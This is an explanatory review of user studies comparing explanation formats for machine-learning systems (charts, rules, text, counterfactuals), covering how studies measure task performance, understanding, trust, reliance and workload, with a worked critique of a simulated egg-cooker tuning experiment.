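# User Studies of Explanation Formats for Machine-Learning Systems: Effects on Task Performance, Understanding, Trust and Workload

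## What is an explanation format, and what do the studies compare?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn a set of inputs into an output. The inputs are called features, such as a loan applicant's income or a patient's age. The output is called a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will repay the loan. Many models combine their features in ways so complicated that even their builders cannot follow a single prediction by hand, so researchers have devised methods that produce a simpler account of the prediction. The explanation format is the form in which that account is presented, such as a bar chart, a list of rules or a few sentences of text. A growing number of controlled experiments test whether the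 format makes any difference to the people who use it.

### Why people want explanations

People accept many machine-learning systems without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that explanations become necessary when designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. For example, a bank may want its lending model to be fair but have no formula that captures fairness, so someone has to look at the model's reasons.

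A model can make accurate predictions while relying on irrelevant features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

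People affected by a decision can use an explanation to understand it, contest it, or get a different decision next time, and European law now supports them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The form of an explanation is therefore part of the legal duty, though the judgment leaves open whether a chart or a paragraph would serve her better.

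### Attributions, rules and counterfactuals

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Two methods of computing these numbers recur in the studies. One is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, which makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation. In one of their examples, the model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache supporting the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

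*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order to get its contribution. The model's average prediction plus all the contributions equals the prediction for the case being explained.

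A rule explanation consists of conditions and a result, such as "if income is below X, refuse". A decision tree is a set of such rules that share their opening conditions. According to *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), numerical weights show which features matter more but not how to change a decision, while rules give the thresholds at which the result changes.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that works, though they add that several different ones may help more, since some circumstances are easier to alter than others. People can use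 such an explanation without understanding how the model works internally. In a credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice accepted that this type of information could be enough.

### One loan decision in three formats

An invented loan decision shows how easily the information in an explanation gets tangled up with its form. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a score, and the bank lends at 50 or above. The average applicant earns £45,000, owes £8,000, has spent four years in the same job and scores 60. Each extra £1,000 of income adds one point, each extra £1,000 of debt removes two, and each extra year in the job adds one. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has been nine years in the job therefore scores 60 − 15 − 8 + 5 = 42, and the bank refuses. (For a model this simple, and features that vary independently, the three contributions are exactly the SHAP values.)

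The bank could explain the refusal with any of these:

- A bar chart, with a bar 15 units long pointing left for income, a bar 8 units long pointing left for debt, and a bar 5 units long pointing right for time in the job.
- A rule: if income is below £38,000, debt is £12,000 or more and time in the job is nine years or less, refuse.
- A sentence: "We refused your application mainly because your income is too low; your existing debt also counted against you."

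All of these explanations are true. From the bars, the applicant can quickly see that income counted against them nearly twice as much as debt, and that the long spell in one job helped. But the bars show no threshold, so the applicant can't tell what income to aim for. The rule gives an income threshold of £38,000 but doesn't show which condition matters most. It also lists nine years in the job among the conditions for refusal, so a reader could easily think this counted against the applicant when it actually helped. The sentence is the quickest to read. It uses the word "mainly" to rank two reasons, but leaves out the job and gives no figures. Whoever writes such a sentence has to choose which reasons to include and in what order, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that textual explanations are prone to simplification, selective emphasis and even invention.

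Explanation content is the information an explanation contains, regardless of format. In the loan example, content and format change together. If applicants who saw the rule were best at naming the income they needed, the most likely reason would be that only the rule includes that figure.

The research literature often blurs the distinction between an explanation's content and its presentation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* sorts formats into numerical, visual, textual and interactive, and classes rules and counterfactuals as textual. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues drew their rules as a tree diagram, and a counterfactual could equally be presented as a slider on a screen. An older review, *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), separated content from presentation and found that most systems presented their explanations as text.

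### Holding the content constant

A fair test of format needs versions with the same content. For the loan, a text version of the bar chart might read: "Your income took 15 points off your score, your debt took off 8, and your time in the job added 5." If the chart has these numbers printed beside its bars, a reader could produce either version from the other. Without the numbers, the text is more exact, so the content is no longer the same.

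The classic statement of this idea is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), which calls two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. Informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a peak or a smooth curve is obvious in the graph but takes work to find in the table. Studies of format try to measure this difference in work while keeping the information fixed. The difference also depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon point out that diagrams will be largely useless to physics students who have never learned to draw inferences from them.

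How information is presented can also affect decisions. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants choosing a model picked the fair one more often when they read the information as text than when they saw it as bar charts.

Matching the content across formats is hard, and recent studies vary widely in how well they do it. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, took unusual care with a system that recommends videos and articles to learners, filling sentence templates with exactly the information behind its charts. But the two versions still differed in more than format. The chart version showed a coloured band of similarity scores beside each recommendation from the start, while the text version kept those scores behind a button. Some participants liked the charts because they required less clicking.

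Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, used a bar chart, a list of rules or a text to advise people on tuning a simulated egg cooker. The text and the rules match closely because the language model GPT-4 wrote the text from the same information as the rules, and the researchers checked its output by hand. The chart matches less closely because its bar lengths show how strongly each setting is likely to affect the egg, which the researchers concede is hard to convey in rules, whereas the rules give a range of values to try.

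Some comparisons change the content of the explanation as well as its format. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with a written narrative as explanations of why a system had flagged a product review as fake. A language model generated the narratives by a separate procedure, so any advantage they have could come from their content as well as their format. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a weighted sum and a decision tree separately to the same neural network, so the two explanations are different approximations of that network. Such studies help a designer choose between two whole explanations, but they cannot show whether the format made one better.

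### The usual experiment

The typical experiment runs online. Researchers recruit participants through a crowd platform such as Prolific, which pays its members to take part in studies, and randomly assign each person to one version of the explanation. Random assignment spreads differences in skill, patience and prior knowledge roughly evenly across the groups. If one group then does better by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the explanation.

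*CoAX* (2026), a fairly typical study, recruited 335 people through Prolific after excluding another 165 who failed questions about how the interface worked. One group received no explanation, and the others received one of two kinds of numerical explanation. Participants did a forward simulation task, predicting what the model would output for a given case.

A study needs a group without explanations to show that any of its formats helps. If it compares only charts and text, the better of the two could still be worse than no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) gave one group no explanations and another group explanations they could act on. As a stricter control, it gave a third group "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. The third group makes it possible to separate the effect of the information from the effect of being given something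 to read.

Researchers must also decide how many versions each person sees. In a between-subjects design each participant sees one condition, while in a within-subjects design each sees several in turn. *CoAX* used a between-subjects design for its types of explanation, so that what people learned from one type could not help them with another. This design needs a larger sample than a within-subjects design, in which each person serves as their own comparison. Ain and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which all 54 participants used both charts and text. They randomised which format came first and found no significant effect of the order.

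Many studies mix the two designs. Chakraborty and colleagues assigned 71 people to each format, but all 213 first cooked three eggs with no explanation and then three more with an explanation. The study therefore compares formats between subjects, and compares having an explanation with having none within subjects. Because everyone cooked without an explanation first, practice could account for part of any improvement, although the researchers varied the eggs and their settings to limit this effect.

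Of the 121 user studies reviewed in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Small samples limit statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists.

### Real users, stand-ins and no users

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified evaluations by how closely they resemble real use, and researchers still use their terms. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. It is cheaper and can draw on far more participants. It includes forward simulation, and also counterfactual simulation, in which a person changes an input so that the model's output changes. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores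 explanations by a formal proxy for clarity, such as how few features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of explanation already shown to work with people.

Most format studies are human-grounded, meaning that they test real people on simplified tasks. The egg cooker, for example, stands in for industrial machinery that engineers tune. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to classify wines and mushrooms, and in their preliminary study they labelled the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. The study by Ain and colleagues is closer to real use because it used a working recommender and courses that the participants chose themselves. Research on how far people follow AI advice shows a similar pattern. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd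 workers, and that about a third simulated the AI.

Even this middle level is rare in the wider field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 128 papers, or 0.7% of the literature it searched, had tested their explanations on people.

Whether a result from crowd workers holds for loan officers or plant engineers depends on how much of the real job the simplified task preserves. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open question in 2017. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that differences in users' expertise may explain some of the contradictions between published findings, and calls for repeating existing studies with different groups of people.

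## How do the studies measure performance, understanding, trust and workload?

Chakraborty and colleagues recorded 19 outcome measures, counting every subscale and total. These covered whether people managed to cook the egg, how many attempts they needed, how well they thought they understood, how much they trusted the system and how hard the work felt. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With 19 measures, they should therefore expect about one significant difference between formats even if the formats have no effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) guarded against this by naming its primary measure in a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before the study begins.

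### Task performance

The most direct measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that a person completes. In the egg study, participants succeeded if they made a perfect egg within five trials, which meant choosing settings that gave a cooking time between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. A cut-off like this is easy to understand but loses information. An egg cooked for 4 minutes 50 seconds counts as a failure, just like one cooked for ten minutes, so the success rate would not show the benefit of a format that brought everyone closer to the target without getting them there.

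The number of trials to success is a finer measure, but it can mislead if the average covers only the successes. Suppose people with one format cook only the two easy eggs, each on the first trial, while people with another format do the same and also cook a hard egg on the fourth trial. The first format averages one trial per success and the second averages two, so the second looks slower even though its users cooked the easy eggs just as fast and succeeded with one more.

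Response time is how long a person takes to answer, and a few very slow answers can distort the average. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, with suggestions from an AI. The mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds but the median was only 5.9, because some people took several minutes. The researchers therefore analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives extreme values less influence. Long times are harder to interpret, because the person may be thinking carefully, struggling, or just reading a longer explanation. Spillner and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their formats to length and complexity.

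When a person makes the final decision after getting a system's advice, researchers can measure joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The researchers set the AI to be right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. A participant who got nine cases right alone and 11 after seeing the suggestions would improve from 60% to 73%, but could have got the same score by accepting every suggestion. Researchers therefore need to compare joint accuracy with the accuracy of the person alone and of the AI alone.

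### Predicting the model's output

People can do well on a task without understanding the model, for example by following good advice blindly. Forward simulation tests understanding more directly:

Forward simulation accuracy = cases where the person's prediction equals the model's output ÷ all cases

Someone who correctly predicts the model's output in 30 of 40 cases scores 75%. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a model that classified 78.2% of its test mushrooms correctly. An expert who could identify every mushroom would therefore match the model about 78% of the time without understanding how it works, so the researchers hid what the two answers stood for.

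A score of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the model gave each of its two outputs half the time, so guessing would score about 50%, and 75% is halfway between that and a perfect score. If 80% of the cases had shared one output, a person who gave that answer every time would have scored 80%. Even a person who applied the explanations perfectly would score only 90%, because the explanations approximated the model and the researchers chose cases in which the two agreed 90% of the time.

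Asking participants to work out the AI's classification tests their understanding only if they can't see the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* withheld the classification in all 20 test trials so that participants would work it out from the explanation. An explanation can also give the answer away. A rule that ends in "refuse" states the answer, while a bar chart leaves the reader to add up the bars, so a test that ignores this difference would favour the rule for reasons unrelated to understanding.

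When participants predict a model's output, their scores measure how well they can apply the explanation if it stays on the screen, or how much they have absorbed if it is removed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested every participant both ways and revealed the model's actual output after each prediction, so participants could also learn from the answers. Even without this feedback, a prediction test would measure only part of understanding, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats as a set of abilities that includes prediction.

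### Changing the model's output

Counterfactual simulation has a similar formula:

Counterfactual accuracy = edits that change the model's output ÷ all edits

The invented loan applicant from earlier scored 42 and needed 50. Suppose a participant tries three separate edits. Raising the income by £5,000 brings the score to 47, and the bank still refuses. Cutting the debt by £4,000 brings it to exactly 50, and raising the income by £40,000 brings it to 82, so the bank lends in both cases. Two of the three edits worked, so the accuracy is 67%.

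Bin Rawshan and colleagues told participants to change one feature as little as possible, but their formula gives the same credit to any edit that works. A £40,000 edit gets full marks even if £8,000 would have been enough. To find out whether people know where the threshold lies, researchers also have to record the size of the edit.

Counterfactual accuracy has no fixed guessing level. The chance that a random edit changes the model's prediction depends on how close the case is to the decision threshold and how far the sliders move. A person who scores 75% on forward simulation and 45% on counterfactual simulation may find the second task harder, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure how much harder.

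Some researchers use the term "counterfactual simulation" for a different task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it means seeing a case with its output and explanation, then predicting the output for an altered version of the case. This is closer to forward simulation, since the person predicts an output and does not edit the case.

### Quizzes and ratings of understanding

Researchers can also measure objective comprehension with a quiz about the system whose questions have right answers. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of recommendations for groups, using three kinds of question: simulating the model, reasoning about counterfactuals and detecting errors. Participants did best at detecting errors, but those questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% right. The other questions had at least four possible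 answers, so guessing would get at most 25% right. The counterfactual questions took nearly two minutes each on average, compared with less than 40 seconds for error detection, partly because each one required several simulations in a row. The researchers recommend using several kinds of task because results can differ between them.

The choice of questions can also favour one format. In the loan example, questions about which feature counted more favour the bar chart, and questions about what income would have been enough favour the rule. A researcher who wrote seven questions of one kind and three of the other would largely determine which format scored higher before anyone took the test.

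Perceived understanding is quicker to measure. Chakraborty and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they had been able to understand the AI's recommendations. A second statement asked the same about how the egg cooker worked. The researchers used only one statement for each measure because the question was narrow, but this means nobody can check whether a person answers related questions consistently.

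Such ratings can also reflect things other than understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way a device works, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. Chakraborty and colleagues also concede that people may have felt they understood more because their eggs came out well. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which counterfactual explanations failed to improve objective understanding, although people's ratings consistently favoured them.

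### Confidence

Researchers measure confidence by asking people after each answer how sure they are, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. A format can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so the average is not very informative by itself. It is more useful to check whether people are more confident when they are right, which is the basic test of calibration.

Suppose someone answers ten questions and gets seven right, with an average confidence of 80 on the right answers and 50 on the wrong ones. The 30-point gap means that this person's low confidence is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. If the average had been 80 for both, their confidence would not have helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

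A stricter test compares confidence with the actual share of right answers, so a person who is 70% sure should be right about 70% of the time. Someone who averages 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong, but is right only half the time, passes the first test and fails this one because they are far too confident overall. Both tests also need enough wrong answers, so an easy task can make good calibration impossible to detect.

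The word "confidence" can also cause confusion. Chakraborty and colleagues report that explanations improved confidence, but they didn't ask participants how sure they were of their own settings. The closest questionnaire item is a statement about being confident in the system's capabilities.

### Trust questionnaires

That statement comes from the Trust in Automation questionnaire, or TiA. Its author, Moritz Körber, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important to the user, whether or not the user can monitor it or step in. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists all 19 statements. They fall into six subscales:

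| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability/Competence | 6 | "The system works reliably." |
| Understanding/Predictability | 4 | "I was able to understand why things happened." |
| Familiarity | 2 | "I already know similar systems." |
| Intention of Developers | 2 | "The developers are trustworthy." |
| Propensity to Trust | 3 | "Automated systems generally work well." |
| Trust in Automation | 2 | "I can rely on the system." |

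People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are negative, such as "A system malfunction is likely", and researchers reverse these ratings by subtracting them from 6, so a 4 becomes a 2. They then average the ratings in each subscale. Chakraborty and colleagues also added up all 19 ratings, which gives a total between 19 and 95. Someone who is neutral throughout scores 57.

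It isn't clear that this total measures trust. In the guide to the questionnaire, *Trust in Automation Questionnaire (TiA)*, Körber (2017) leaves open whether a total score is meaningful and notes that the English version still needs validation. Only two of the 19 statements are directly about trust in the system, so a person who moved from 2 to 4 on both would gain only four of a possible 76 points. The total can also rise for reasons that have little to do with trust. In Körber's theory, for example, familiarity influences trust but is not part of it. Participants in the egg study filled in the questionnaire after each half of the experiment. By the second time, they had more experience of the system, which alone could make them more likely to agree that they knew similar ones.

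The catalogue's reviewers rate TiA at 62%, judging that it met eight of 13 criteria for developing a questionnaire. The unmet criteria include a large enough sample for the number of statements first tried and a second test of whether the statements in each subscale belong together.

Other questionnaires have almost the same name. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) covers an older one by Jian and colleagues, which has 12 statements rated from 1 to 7, so scores from the two can't be compared directly. Researchers also reword the statements. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the "Trust in Automation Scale" has ten statements about the explanation ("This explanation is reliable") instead of the system. Trust in an explanation can easily differ from trust in the system. For example, when the explanation exposed a text classifier's dependence on message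 headers, people had good reason to trust the explanation and distrust the classifier.

### Reliance

Researchers can also record whether people follow the system's advice instead of asking them about trust. In a two-step procedure, a person makes a first choice and, if the AI disagrees, either keeps it or switches to the AI's answer. The switch rate is the share of these disagreements that end in a switch.

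A high switch rate is good only if the AI deserves to be followed. Take the invented participant who got nine of 15 cases right alone, working with an AI that got 11 right. Suppose they disagreed on six cases, of which the AI was right about four and the person about two. The person switched on three of the four cases where the AI was right and on one of the two where it was wrong. The overall switch rate is four out of six, or 67%, but it hides two very different numbers:

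- The person switched in 75% of the cases where the AI was right. Spillner and colleagues call this warranted trust, and they call the remaining 25%, where the person stuck with a wrong answer, undertrust.
- The person switched in 50% of the cases where the AI was wrong. This is overreliance, or "overtrust" in their terms.

Three switches gained a right answer and one lost one, which is how the person got from nine to 11.

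Some studies show participants the AI's answer from the start, so they can measure only how often the final decision agrees with it. That rate includes both decisions where the participant followed the AI and decisions where they would have given the same answer anyway. The invented participant's final decisions agreed with the AI in 13 of 15 cases (87%), although they changed their mind only four times.

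The two-step procedure also has a drawback, because it makes people commit to a choice before they see any advice. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it, and they wonder whether the procedure reduces overreliance but increases undertrust. A switch also doesn't prove that the person read the explanation. When the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, 87% of participants missed it.

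### Workload

Most of the studies that measure workload use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire developed for tasks such as flying a helicopter simulator. People rate a task on six scales, each a line divided into 20 intervals and scored from 0 to 100. In NASA's original procedure they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. Here is one invented person's result:

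| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding or searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | How successful the person felt (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
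| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Sum | | 230 | 15 | 780 |

The weighted total is 780 ÷ 15 = 52. Many researchers skip the weights to save time and use the raw total, the average of the six ratings, which here is 230 ÷ 6 = 38.3. The weighted total is higher because this person's highest ratings were on the scales that mattered most to them. Some researchers have found that the two totals usually rise and fall together, but a raw score from one study shouldn't be compared with a weighted score from another.

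The performance scale runs from "good" on the left to "poor" on the right, so a low rating means success, while the other five scales run from "low" to "high". According to NASA's own instructions, this has confused some people. Many online versions reverse the performance scale so that a high number means success, and researchers who use them need to subtract the rating from 100 before averaging. The person in the table would have given 80 on such a scale, and leaving the 80 unreversed would raise the raw total from 38.3 to 48.3.

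Failing to reverse the performance score can hide a real improvement, because people who feel more successful then appear to have a heavier workload. Chakraborty and colleagues published raw workload totals of 44.8 without explanations and 44.1 with them, which match a plain average with performance left unreversed. Reversing it gives about 49.0 and 42.6, a much larger fall.

Even when the total is correct, the separate scales are often more informative. Studies of explanations involve clicking and reading, so physical demand is nearly irrelevant, yet it makes up a sixth of the raw score. An explanation that cut mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else would lower the total by only two. The ratings are also subjective. According to NASA's instructions, some people feel their workload must have been low if they did well, so a format that improves success may lower the reported load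 without making the explanation any easier to read.

Chakraborty and colleagues added a simpler question after every egg, asking how difficult the task was on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can also look for signs of workload in behaviour. A slow response may indicate a heavy mental load, but it is ambiguous here too. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look and for how long. It can show whether they looked at the explanation at all, and Spillner and colleagues suggest using it for that purpose. But a long look at one bar of a chart could mean that the reader finds it important or can't make sense of it.

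## Does a bar chart, a rule list or a text help people most in a tuning task?

In the egg study by Chakraborty and colleagues, no format clearly beat the others. In the study, 213 people tuned a simulated egg cooker, first without explanations and then with a bar chart, a list of rules or a text. People cooked nearly twice as many perfect eggs once they had an explanation, and none of the overall measures differed significantly between formats. The researchers concluded that explanations matter, whatever their format. The experiment gives some support to both parts of this conclusion, but less than these results suggest.

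### Bayesian optimisation

The egg cooker represents equipment that engineers have to tune, such as engines and lasers. These machines have many settings, and nobody has a formula for the best combination, so engineers can only try one and measure the result, which is often slow and expensive. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings in few tries.

The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the combinations tested so far. For any untested combination, the Gaussian process gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. The method chooses the next combination to test by balancing a good predicted result against high uncertainty, since a test in an uncertain area improves the model most. It then adds the new measurement and repeats the cycle, and at the end it recommends a set of values.

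Those values may still be off because the model only approximates the machine, so engineers have to make the final adjustments themselves. They get only a list of numbers, which doesn't show which ones are already right. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, real systems often have more than 25 settings.

### How TNTRules produces its advice

Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, introduced TNTRules, short for Tune-No-Tune Rules, to fill this gap. It works on the finished Gaussian process:

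1. It picks many combinations of settings at random from the whole range and gets the model's predicted result and standard deviation for each.
2. It groups similar combinations, starting with each one on its own and repeatedly merging the closest groups.
3. It keeps a merged group only if the predicted results inside it vary by less than a set threshold. Areas where the predictions vary a lot therefore end up in small groups of their own.
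4. It turns each group into a rule. The lowest and highest value of each setting in the group become the condition, and the predicted results, plus or minus two standard deviations, become the outcome.
5. It scores the rules, giving half the weight to how likely a rule's area is to contain the best solution, and discards the low scorers.

A final step tests which settings would improve the result if changed. These get the label "tune" and a range, and the rest get "do not tune". In one example, which explained the recommended settings for training a small neural network, the advice was to leave four settings alone, choose a different batch size (the number of examples the network processes at once), and try 19 to 49 passes through the data.

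The 2024 paper tested TNTRules with formal scores, such as how few rules it needed, and involved no users. The egg study was the first to show people the advice from TNTRules.

### One ostrich egg

The simulated cooker has six settings. A standard formula for boiling eggs turns them into a cooking time in seconds:

Cooking time = λ × M^(2/3) × ln[r × (T_water − T_egg) ÷ (T_water − T_yolk)]

Here λ stands for the egg's thermal properties, M for its mass in grams and r for its yolk-to-white ratio. T_egg is the egg's starting temperature, and T_yolk is the temperature at the edge of the yolk when the egg is done. The sixth setting, altitude, lowers the boiling point of the water, T_water. People in the study adjust the egg and get the cooking time as the result, whereas a real cook has to take the egg as it is and choose the time.

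For the ostrich egg, participants saw the recommended values in a table. Those with an explanation also got advice:

| Setting | Recommended value | Advice | Value that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (fixed) | 251 | Do not tune | 251 |
| Thermal properties | 35 | Do not tune | 35 |
| Yolk-to-white ratio | 0.8 | Tune, 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Egg temperature | 32°C | Tune, 32 to 34 | 34°C |
| Yolk temperature | 63°C | Tune, 61 to 62 | 62°C |
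| Altitude (fixed) | 0 | Do not tune | 0 |

With the recommended values, the part of the formula before the logarithm is 1,393 and the logarithm is 0.385. The egg cooks for 537 seconds, almost nine minutes, and is overcooked. The values in the last column reduce the logarithm to 0.195 and the time to 4 minutes 32 seconds, which is within the range for a perfect egg.

The rule list had the form "No tune: …, Tune: …", with a range after each setting to be tuned. The text put the same advice into two sentences, starting "Maintain stability for" and "Fine-tune". The chart had a bar for each setting, and blue bars marked the settings to leave alone. Each bar's direction and length showed whether changing the setting would probably make the result worse, and by how much.

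### The procedure

The researchers recruited 225 people through Prolific and paid each of them $3.70 for about 25 minutes. The instructions warned that dragon eggs explode, and an attention check later asked which egg not to cook. The researchers excluded the 12 people who couldn't answer. The remaining 213 were familiar with real eggs, and 73% cooked frequently or very frequently.

Every participant practised on a chicken egg, then cooked three eggs with only the table of recommended values and another three with the table and one of the explanation formats. They had up to five trials per egg. After each trial, they learned whether the egg was undercooked, slightly undercooked, perfect, slightly overcooked or overcooked. If it was perfect, they moved on to the next task.

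The researchers chose the eggs for each half at random, and each participant cooked all six types once. Difficult eggs were therefore about as likely to appear with explanations as without. The eggs varied widely in difficulty. The ostrich egg starts more than four minutes over the perfect time, while the formula gives the duck egg 4 minutes 5 seconds at its recommended values, only 15 seconds too short.

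### Results

Without explanations, participants cooked 185 of 639 eggs perfectly (29%). With explanations, they cooked 344 of 639 perfectly (54%). The average number of trials they needed also fell, from 2.39 without explanations to between 1.47 and 1.72 with them, depending on the format. This count runs from 0 to 4, so it appears to leave out the successful trial.

People also felt they understood more. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that they could understand the recommendations rose from 3.38 to 3.92, and agreement that they understood how the machine worked rose from 3.12 to 3.70. Total trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2. Mental demand, effort and frustration fell, and people rated their own performance much higher.

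The formats differed little on any of this. Where the table has an arrow, it shows the average before and after the explanations appeared; the other figures are averages with explanations:

| Measure | Chart | Rules | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed (0–4) | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| Understood the recommendations (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Understood the machine (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Total trust (19–95) | 60.2 → 62.8 | 56.4 → 59.9 | 59.3 → 60.9 |
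| Mental demand (0–100) | 66.0 → 59.6 | 64.1 → 59.4 | 64.3 → 56.8 |
| Effort (0–100) | 66.7 → 57.0 | 60.8 → 54.5 | 65.5 → 61.5 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 47.7 → 39.9 | 49.5 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 44.6 |
| Own performance (0–100, higher is better) | 37.8 → 56.6 | 33.8 → 53.1 | 40.6 → 53.5 |

The researchers report no significant difference in success rates between formats (p = .47), but the paper's text and tables do not give a separate rate for each format. They conclude that the formats are "equally effective". The test does not establish this, since a study with 71 people per format could easily miss a modest difference.

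The paper also says that different formats have "distinct advantages", which seems inconsistent with its title. It bases this claim on which changes were significant within each group. For instance, frustration fell by 9.1 points with the rules, which was significant, and by 7.8 points with the chart, which was not. That 1.3-point difference is no reason to prefer rules. When the researchers compared the formats directly, they found no significant difference on any workload scale.

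Whether rules look best or worst for trust depends on whether one compares gains or final scores. The group that got rules started with the lowest trust, gained the most (3.5 points, against 2.6 for the chart and 1.6 for the text) and still finished lowest. The researchers had a baseline for every participant but describe no comparison of formats that takes it into account.

### Practice or explanations?

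Participants always did the half without explanations first. Before seeing an explanation, each had worked on four eggs, including the practice one, and had made up to 20 attempts. Practice may therefore account for some of the rise from 29% to 54%.

Chakraborty and colleagues anticipated this objection. They gave every egg different values and different settings to adjust. Nobody cooked the same egg twice, so remembering the answer for one egg wouldn't help with the next. They say this ruled out learning effects.

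It rules out only one kind of learning. The same formula governs every egg, so heavier eggs, colder eggs and eggs with a higher yolk-to-white ratio always take longer to cook. A participant who worked this out in the first half could use it in the second. For example, the duck egg starts out slightly undercooked. A participant who knew that colder eggs take longer could lower its temperature from 8°C to 4°C and get a perfect egg on the first trial, without reading any explanation.

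A fourth group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown whether people improved through practice alone. A rise in success from the first egg to the third in the existing data for the half without explanations would also show that people were learning, but the paper doesn't report success by the order in which the eggs were cooked.

Practice is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, though, because the explanations made the task much easier for anyone who read them. In the ostrich task, the table alone leaves four sliders free. In steps of one unit, or 0.1 for the yolk-to-white ratio, they allow over 100,000 combinations, only some of which work. The ranges advised in the explanations leave 12 combinations, two of which produce a perfect egg. Still, nobody can tell how many of the 25 percentage points came from the explanations.

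### Explanation or better advice?

That same advice raises a doubt about what the study tested, because it corrected the recommendation instead of giving the reasons for it, as an explanation usually would. The recommended yolk-to-white ratio for the ostrich egg was 0.8, but the explanation's advice was to use 0.6 to 0.7. The recommended yolk temperature of 63°C was also outside the advised range.

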